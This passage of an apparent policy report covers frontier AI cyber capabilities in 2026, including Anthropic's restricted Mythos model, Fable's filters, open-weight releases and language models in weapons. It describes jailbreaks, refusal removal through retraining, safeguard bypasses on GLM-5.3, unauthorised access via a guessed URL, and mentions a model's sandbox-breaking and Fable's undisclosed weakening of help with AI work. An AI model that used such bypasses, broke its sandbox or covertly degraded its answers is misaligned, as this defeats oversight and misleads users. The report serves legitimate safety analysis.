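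AI companies can profit both from models that contribute to cyberattacks and from selling defences against those attacks. Nanos and colleagues forecast that AI companies will earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027, and wrote, "The labs are creating the disease, and selling the vaccine." This description fits the 2025 campaigns, in which attackers used Anthropic's product, better than the autumn 2026 attacks that relied on open-weight models from other developers. But the prospect of such sales gives a company a reason to end a head start early, since every organisation still waiting for access is a potential customer.

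## Claude Mythos and Fable: from restricted access to a filtered public version

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had a comparable model. Nine weeks later, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to anyone, with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model.

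### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of zero-days, flaws that the software's developers did not know about. It found nearly all of them without human guidance, and they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, had been in that operating system for 27 years despite its reputation for tight security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

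To use a flaw, an attacker also needs an exploit. Anthropic tested its models' ability to write exploits for flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the results. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

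Britain's AI Security Institute reports its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, where the first version had failed.

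If an attacker can fail without consequence, a 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But on a real network, a failed attempt may alert someone. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

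### Whether other models could find the same flaws

Ten days after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel." They thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but it had not disclosed how often Mythos Preview reported flaws in sound code. Researchers had found that similar models could detect nearly every real flaw and still invent plausible ones in correct code. If Mythos Preview did this too, skilled people would have to sort through thousands of false alarms.

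They also questioned how large an advance it was. Aisle, a security company, had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview, but less than it seems to, because a tester who replicates a published example already knows that a flaw exists, whereas Mythos Preview had to search for it. Mythos Preview was also far ahead of Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, which is a separate skill.

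Later comparisons suggest that Mythos has a modest lead over other models in finding flaws. In November, Anthropic tested its newest models on 1,829 published flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%. A security firm also told Anthropic that, of the confirmed bugs Mythos found, one in six were missed by every other frontier model it had tried, which means that at least one of those models found each of the rest.

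Rivals were also improving quickly. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore give defenders some time, but it could not stop the ability from spreading.

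### Who had access, and who got in anyway

The 11 outside partners that Anthropic named at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

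The restriction failed on the first day. According to The Next Web, a small group from a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased models guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Both articles relay reporting by Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

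The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that the access had affected its own systems. But the group was still using Mythos Preview when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. A more hostile group might have gained access the same way, through a contractor's environment, without telling a journalist.

### More than ten thousand flaws, far fewer fixes

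Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, including 400 serious ones.

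Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The number shrank at each later stage.

| Stage reached by May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview reported the flaw | 6,202 |
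| A person had checked it | 1,752 |
| The check confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| The check also confirmed the severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530, some of them unchecked at the maintainers' request |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

These figures partly address Schneier and Lie's point. About one in ten of the checked reports was a false alarm, and nearly three in ten were real but less serious than the model had rated them. A human team would still have to review every report, but most of that time would not be wasted.

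Patching became the bottleneck because the model had sped up only the first step, finding flaws. After it reports a flaw, a person has to reproduce it, reassess its severity, check that it hasn't already been fixed and write to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then design a fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers were already struggling with poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

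The May count was also early, because maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it could miss fixes they made without announcing them. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

By November the open-source backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had been added since September. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were real, because it was unclear how Anthropic treated duplicates and withdrawn reports.

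The fix rate was 0.6% (217 of 37,966 findings), but most of those findings had never reached the public record. In September, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that only 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The 202 fixes at that time were 7% of the ledger. By November, the number of public findings had grown to 7,349, and the fixed share had fallen to 3%. Findings waited first at Anthropic and then with the maintainers, whose backlog grew as Anthropic worked through its own.

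The ledger also leaves out much of the project because it covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that it therefore omits repairs that Microsoft or Cisco make quietly to their own products. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, which suggests that companies were busy. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000* (2026). Nobody has published a matching total for fixes.

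When it launched a broader defence programme in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." The rise in attacks that autumn was a poor test of defenders' head start, because most of the attackers used exposed passwords and bad settings, which better code does not fix. VulnCheck's figures may be more relevant. It counted 442 flaws that Anthropic was publicly credited with finding, and knew of two that attackers had exploited.

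### One model sold as two products

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model. Anthropic explains that classifiers check each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) before Fable can respond. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity classifiers.

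When a classifier flags an honest user's request by mistake, the user still gets a competent answer rather than a refusal. A hacker whose request is flagged gets only what Opus 4.8 already offered. As long as the classifiers work, Fable adds almost no risk in the subjects they cover.

Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on the company's hacking tests when the classifiers were on and nobody tried to evade them. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, but the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them. To help with this, it began keeping all business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days,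 since some attacks are visible only across many requests.

A jailbreak soon led the US government to restrict exports of both models, which returned on July 1 with a new classifier that stopped the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

### The cost to legitimate security work

Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking too much. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is an average across all users, and the rate for security staff could be much higher. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers rerouted every one of them, this would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, yet security staff would never get an answer from Fable.

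Early reports suggested that the burden fell heavily on defenders. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable passed routine work, such as incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. These are defensive tasks, but they involve the same malicious code and stolen credentials that appear in an attacker's requests.

The filters also cost Anthropic business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the filters. Anthropic said that with version 5.1, in September, some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Pogorelec reports that version 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% in early tests. If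 both reductions apply to the same user, 100 blocks in June would fall to about 16 in November.

Fable 5.2 still blocks writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before, which could be true despite fewer blocks if the removed ones were mistakes. But outsiders have had less opportunity to check. Anthropic reportedly did not give the AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

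| Date in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Price per million tokens read / written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 7 | None | Mythos Preview, about 50 organisations | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| June 2 | None | Mythos Preview, about 200 organisations | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, vetted partners | $10 / $50 for Fable |
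| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, by application | $8 / $40 |

The price cuts matter for defence because scanning a large program uses many tokens. A scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview. The same scan costs $120 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Caution, marketing or a shortage of computing power

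Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz," but he thought Anthropic's caution was probably justified. He traced the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quoted the leading Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that AI-generated security reports had recently changed from obvious rubbish to real findings. Together with the British tests, this makes it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing.

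Commercial motives are easier to see in the decision to release. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a public version. A week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were ready and that it had been improving them for months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. Dianne Na Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

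The two statements may be less contradictory than they look. On June 2 Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. On June 9 it settled for strong ones, writing that it had put a quick, safe release first "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." A company under no commercial pressure could have worked on precision for a few more months, but that would have delayed access for programmers, scientists and everyone else whose work the filters did not affect.

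Some of the filters protect Anthropic as well as the public. The distillation classifier makes Claude harder for rivals to copy. At launch, Fable also deliberately gave weaker help with building advanced AI, without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile." Anthropic soon changed the rule so that users would receive a notice. The Batch thought the division between Fable and Mythos was reasonable, but still objected to a company limiting work that might compete with its own.

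Anthropic was also short of computing power. It included Fable 5 in its monthly subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for each use until Anthropic had enough capacity. A company that cannot serve everyone loses fewer sales by withholding a model, so the shortage may have reduced the sales Anthropic lost by being cautious in April. But the shortage does not explain why Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of use, or why it filtered requests by subject. It could have saved computing power by raising the price or limiting everyone's use.

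### Who gets defended first

Giving the largest software companies early access protects many people, because billions use their products. Schneier and Lie accepted this but worried about other software, such as medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks' programs. Models are worse at analyzing such software because little of it appears in their training data. An attacker who knows the field can guide Mythos to flaws that a defender who simply runs it may miss. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for academic researchers and specialists in these fields, along with independent audits and published error rates.

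They also objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or power grid, people with no say in the decision would suffer the consequences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was choosing users for its own security models in much the same way.

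Wider access also makes leaks like the Discord group's more likely. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, and required each to meet its security standards first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

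In August, Anthropic found a way to share some of the benefit of Mythos without giving people direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Users have nowhere to type a request for an exploit. The list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so Anthropic's own scanner is for code that the customer owns.

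In October, Anthropic then replaced the invitation list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter checks. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), individuals may apply for the level that covers incident response and malware analysis, but only organisations may apply for the one that covers penetration testing. Independent researchers, who find many flaws in other people's products, therefore still have less access than a company's security team.

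Open-source maintainers have a different problem, a lack of time, which access to a better model does not solve. In October Anthropic began offering them free, regular scans, but VulnCheck criticised the offer for leaving maintainers to check the results. By November, the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

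## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could decide who used Claude Mythos because it kept the model on servers it controlled. Developers that publish their models' weights permanently give up this control. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these developers can no longer monitor private copies, ban anyone from using them or add a classifier to them, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. Attackers ran cheap open-weight models in the autumn of 2026, and armed forces can adapt such models too.

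### Why companies publish weights anyway

Publishing weights can help a company that is short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could run K3 on their own hardware. Moonshot loses some sales this way, but it gains users it could not have served and draws developers away from closed American rivals.

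Many customers want control that a closed model does not give them. They can run an open model on their own premises, retrain it and combine it with others, usually at lower cost, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). In late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, according to data cited in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). OpenRouter's users tend to shop around, so the share across the whole market may be lower.

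National rivalry is another reason. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amazon presented Ergo, the open model it released on December 1, 2026, as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. The Paris company Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web.

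### gpt-oss: training a model for harm before releasing it

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models had usually tested how often the published version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker would retrain the model before using it. They therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, themselves. They published their findings but not the retrained models.

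They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least $1 million worth of computing, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

1. *Remove the refusals.* OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's general abilities held up.
2. *Train a version for biology.* This version learned to search the web while answering biology questions. It also practised finding mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions.
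3. *Train a version for hacking.* It practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with standard attack tools and web access. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions.
4. *Compare the results.* OpenAI tested these versions against its closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The hacking comparison used only o3.

OpenAI's safety framework calls a model's biological ability "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this level, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

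In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. It could not match experts at correcting laboratory instructions. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

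The hacking training barely helped. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The trained model often misjudged time limits or abandoned a promising approach, and more practice at hacking did not fix these general weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but not when trying to stay hidden on a live network.

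According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. That conclusion contributed to the decision to release it.

The study gives stronger support to the claim that the marginal risk was small than to the claim that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, which gave gpt-oss an advantage, and it still came out only slightly ahead. But OpenAI used simple tools and a fairly small set of training examples, which included no real zero-days, so an attacker with better methods might get more from the model. The researchers also acknowledged that some differences between models were within the range of chance.

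The hacking result soon became outdated as a guide to open models in general, because within a year an open-weight model could take over a simulated company network without help. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels even if each added little risk, a weakness of any method that compares a model only with its competitors. They therefore recommended considering absolute risk as well.

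### Kimi K3: strong in general, weaker at hacking

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best closed models on popular tests. It ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on one evaluation of office work by AI agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and did not market K3 as a cheap substitute.

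*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights on schedule later that month, but under a restrictive licence. Moonshot can enforce the licence against a company that hosts K3 commercially, but can do little about an anonymous hacker with a copy.

Four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They tested K3 on the same simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, and 28.5 for the leading American models. In one of ten attempts, K3 took over the whole network.

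The agencies also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The test gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, and K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never completed the final step of running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

These comparisons understate how much K3 adds to what a criminal can do. The agencies switched off the American safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3 attempted attacks even with its safeguards on. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the agencies ran only some of their tests.

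K3 does much better on tests of ordinary conversation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, gives K3 a score of 0.975 out of 1 for safety over several turns of chat. Such a high score is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model will carry out a cyberattack when connected to hacking tools.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports similar findings about K3's skill. K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes more reliably than GLM-5.2. When searching for new flaws, it did relevant work but never demonstrated a breach of security.

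The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other work. American critics allege that Moonshot trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable. If so, Fable's filters might have kept Fable's hacking ability out of the answers used to train K3.

In October Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 trained much more on practical tasks, and promised to release the weights by November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had reduced the hacking material in the training data before releasing the weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) praised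 Moonshot for describing frankly how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but noted that outsiders could not check the figures until they had the weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the best open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate depends on the test. GLM-5.2 was less far behind on short tasks than on long attacks, although AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI separately found a lag of 4 months in hacking and 6 months in overall ability.

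| Open model | Comparable closed model | What the testers compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI); hacking ability (CAISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Overall ability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
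| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Average steps on the same network, 17 and 16 | 5 months |

If open models trail closed ones by five months, restricting a closed model gives defenders about five months before attackers can download something similar. Defenders cannot spend all of that time searching for flaws, because they also need time to fix them. Suppose it takes 30 days to check a reported flaw, 14 days to write a fix and 30 days for customers to install it, or 74 days in all. With a lag of 150 days, defenders can repair only the flaws they find in the first 76 days. With a lag of 300 days, the upper end of AISI's range for 2025, they would have had 226 days to search. Halving the lag therefore cuts the search time by about two-thirds. Project Glasswing's backlog suggests that checking can take much longer than 30 days.

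On June 2, 2026, Anthropic forecast Mythos-class rivals in 6 to 12 months and warned that other companies might release such models without safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights about two weeks later. The weights came out less than three months after the forecast and less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived." They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

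Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Z.ai is a competitor and the finding supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Irregular's results are more modest. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.3, the first rival with some of Mythos's abilities, therefore arrived sooner than Anthropic had forecast. But Anthropic had predicted that many companies would catch up, and the period it named began only this week.

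### What defenders and researchers gain

AISI does some of its safety research on open models because the work requires access to the weights. Independent researchers can do the same without a developer's permission. Open models also give security teams privacy, since an organisation that cannot accept Anthropic's 30-day storage of its traffic can run one without sending data to anyone.

Open models also help defenders with small budgets. At advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Z.ai released a code-scanning service alongside GLM-5.3, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggested the model could be "a gift" to companies looking for hidden bugs. Small security firms and independent researchers, whose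 work Fable's filters often block, may have no comparable alternative.

But attackers pay the same low prices. James Q. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that defenders cannot yet trust AI tools enough to use them in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers in the short term.

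Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent concentrated power. Publishing the weights removes the developer's veto over who may use the model. But even if each parameter took only half a byte, K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. GLM-5.3 is a greater concern because its 320 billion parameters would need about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a single server that a criminal group could own.

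Most of these benefits would remain if a developer delayed release. Researchers and small companies lose something by waiting six months for a model, but they still get the model, whereas a developer that publishes too early cannot correct the mistake. The argument for delay is therefore strong for the few models that extend what attackers can do, but weak for the rest.

### Checks before publishing weights

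A test result means little unless the developer says what kind of attacker the test assumes. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes with several levels each: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Writing this description first also stops developers from looking at the results and then choosing the attacker who makes the model look safest.

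The gpt-oss study partly did this. Its imaginary attacker had skill and money. Assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the result probably overstates what a novice could do alone. It is less informative about a government laboratory with more money and several years to work. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

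Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, in the hope that the model never learns it. This should be harder to undo than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss, but after it removed the refusals, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction. This is weak evidence against filtering, though, because a model may learn much the same from half the examples. Filtering is likely to be even harder for hacking, because writing an exploit draws on the programming skill that customers are paying for.

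A third option is to delay publishing the weights. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Two weeks is enough time to test a model but not to fix many of the problems found. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download GLM-5.3 can run it without them.

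Moonshot's approach of weakening the model itself avoids that problem if the weakness lasts. An attacker could try to restore the missing skill with further training. Outside testers would have to try the same thing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out how much it costs. Even if K3.1 Pro passes such a test, attackers can still download K3 and GLM-5.3.

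## Generative models in autonomous weapons

Armed forces can download open-weight models, and they also buy access to closed ones. But the part of a weapon that finds and hits a target is rarely a language model. Autonomous weapons, as provisionally defined in the *Rolling text* (2025) of a UN group of government experts (GGE on LAWS), existed long before ChatGPT. Israel's Harpy drone, already on the export market in the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source.

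Newer drones mostly use image recognition. Engineers train a small model on labelled pictures of tanks or trucks, and it checks each frame from the drone's camera for a match. Such a model fits on a cheap chip and can run many times a second. A large language model can take seconds to respond, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second. Language models are more useful for working with documents, plans and spoken orders.

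### What a language model does in a weapon system

| Role | What the model does | What people still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing intelligence | Summarises reports, translates messages and answers questions about them | What the information means and whether to act on it |
| Proposing targets | Combines reports and sensor data into a ranked list | Which targets to attack |
| Translating orders | Turns a commander's words into routes and tasks for each drone | The order, and any later approval to fire |
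| Choosing to fire | Judges that an object fits the order and triggers the attack | Only the instructions they gave beforehand |

These roles overlap in practice. If a model summarises 500 reports and omits the one that mentions a school beside an ammunition depot, it has influenced the choice of target. Translating an order also involves interpreting it. "Secure the bridge" could mean guarding it, stopping traffic or attacking whoever holds it.

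Human approval also becomes a weaker check as each operator supervises more drones. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every five minutes, the operator has an average of 15 seconds for each decision.

### A hobbyist's rifle and the Pentagon's drone contest

A video that spread online in January 2025 showed a motorised rifle mount that a hobbyist known as STS 3D had connected to OpenAI's programming interface for spoken conversation. The hobbyist announced an attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle swung and fired in those directions. The model translated speech into motor commands after the hobbyist had chosen where to shoot. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited people from using its service to develop or operate weapons. The company told the news site Futurism that it had identified the violation and ordered the hobbyist to stop.

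OpenAI could enforce its policy by cutting off access, but the hobbyist still had the turret and could have replaced OpenAI's model with a downloadable one.

On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026). Competitors had to build software that lets a commander direct fleets of many kinds of uncrewed vehicles through spoken, typed or touch instructions. Each stage is harder than the last, and a company that fails one is eliminated. Frank Donovan, the general who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said that the human, "the ethical decision maker," must always understand what the system is doing and why.

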